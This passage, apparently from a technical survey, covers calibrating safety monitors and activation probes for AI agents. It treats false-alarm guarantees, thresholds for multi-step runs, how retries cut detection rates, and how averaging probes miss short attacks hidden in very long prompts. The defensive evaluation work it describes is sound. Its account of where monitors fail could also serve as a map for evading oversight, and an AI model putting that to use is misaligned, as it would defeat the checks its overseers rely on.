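The guarantee requires the calibration negatives and the future negatives to be independent draws from the same distribution. Real traffic can violate this even if the monitor stays the same, for example when a new group of users arrives, and an update to the language model also breaks it. The calibration negatives must also not be used to build the probe, including to choose its layer or training objective.

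The 95% is the minimum share of possible calibration samples that would give a threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. Even when every assumption holds, a company that certifies 20 monitors separately should therefore expect up to one of them, on average, to exceed its limit.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all negatives. In AgentDojo, a text-based monitor that Gao used for comparison had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The 14.3% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms in 14 cases. But even with a much larger sample, a limit on the average would still allow one group to have a rate this high. Limiting the rate for each group requires enough negatives from each group.

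### Many checks on one task

An agent may take dozens of steps, and a monitor may check every one. If each check on a harmless run has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms in ten checks is 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%, so 40.1% of harmless runs with ten checks raise at least one. With 20 checks, the share rises to 64.2%.

Real checks on the same run usually aren't independent, because they share most of their text. With ten checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if their false alarms never coincide. The rate per check therefore doesn't determine the rate per run, as with the flagged calls in *Pre-Crime for Agents*.

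One solution is to divide the limit by the number of checks. A false alarm rate of 0.5% per check keeps the chance of any false alarm in ten checks at or below 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. But the two-normal classifier would then catch only 28% of positives at each check. A better way is to take the highest score from each harmless calibration run and set the threshold on these maxima. If checks in the same run tend to give similar scores, the maxima are lower and so is the threshold. The 59 negatives must then be 59 independent runs, not 59 steps.

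Gao set the AgentDojo thresholds this way, counting up to ten attempts at the same task as one case. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, the text-based monitor detected 35.7% of positive cases at the 5% limit. It detected 19.4% with three attempts, 9.1% with five, and 5.3% with ten. Some of these figures come from very few cases (only 14 positives with one attempt), but they show that a result for single attempts can't be assumed to hold for an agent that retries.

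Memorization probes check every token, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether waiting for several high scores in a row reduces unnecessary alarms. When their probe fires, it triggers a change to the activation to try to stop the model from reciting. On Pythia-2.8B, the probe fired at least once in 78.4% of ordinary passages of 40 generated tokens. If it had a 10% chance of firing on each token independently, it would have fired in 98.5% of them. Requiring two high scores in a row cut the rate from 78.4% to 49.7% in ordinary passages and from 96.9% to 89.4% in memorized ones. The intervention then reduced recitation by 49.0 percentage points, compared with 52.3 when a single high score was enough.

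Raising the threshold without requiring two scores reduced recitation by 45.4 points for the same number of spoiled tokens, so the two-score rule was slightly better. The two-score rule worked badly on Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe fired in every ordinary and memorized answer under the simple rule. It still fired in 83.7% of ordinary answers under the two-score rule, and the reduction in recitation shrank from 45.8 to 14.8 points. The two-score rule therefore has to be tested on each model.

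The same problem affects probes that read long prompts, because the highest score among many tokens tends to be higher than the highest among few. Kramár and colleagues compared a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens with one that takes the highest value of a running average. They chose both thresholds on short prompts, and both probes flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts. The long test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average:

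| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Linear, highest running average | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 3.0 |

A short attack barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the averaging probe misses it. A probe that uses the highest running average detects the attack but has many more chances to score high by accident. The selected probe avoids most of this trade-off by taking weighted averages within ten-token windows and using the highest one. It still flagged long prompts more often than short ones, and developers need long harmless prompts to measure how much more often.

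### What a monitor evaluation should state

A reader who wants to know whether a monitor will stay within its limit needs the following information:

1. The source of the calibration negatives and the number of independent ones. "A 5% threshold from 200 curated instructions" describes a different monitor from "a 5% threshold from 1,000 user prompts", even if the probe is the same. If the evaluation claims a guarantee, it should give the confidence level.
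2. What counts as one negative. It could be a prompt, a step, a run or a task with several attempts, and the evaluation should give the typical number of checks in each.
3. The false-positive rate on separate, realistic traffic. It needs counts as well as percentages, because no false alarms in 75 cases is still compatible with a rate of almost 5%. Important groups of users or tasks should have their own figures.
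4. Detection at that same threshold for each kind of attack, with the number of examples. MTK catches 14 of 19 prompts in one small family on Llama-2, which is 74%, but the 95% interval runs from 51% to 88%. For detectors that use reference prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with several reference sets. On Mistral, changing only the reference set moved MTK's detection of SAA anywhere between 0% and 100%.
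5. What a monitor that reads only the text achieves at the same limit. For high-stakes conversations, Gao found that adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% limit, which is a better argument for using a probe than its AUROC.
6. What "detected" means. A flagged attack prompt isn't always a prevented harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 model outputs that an automatic grader had called harmful, only three contained harmful instructions that someone could act on.

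The AUROC for each kind of attack belongs in the report too, because it helps to explain poor detection at the chosen limit.
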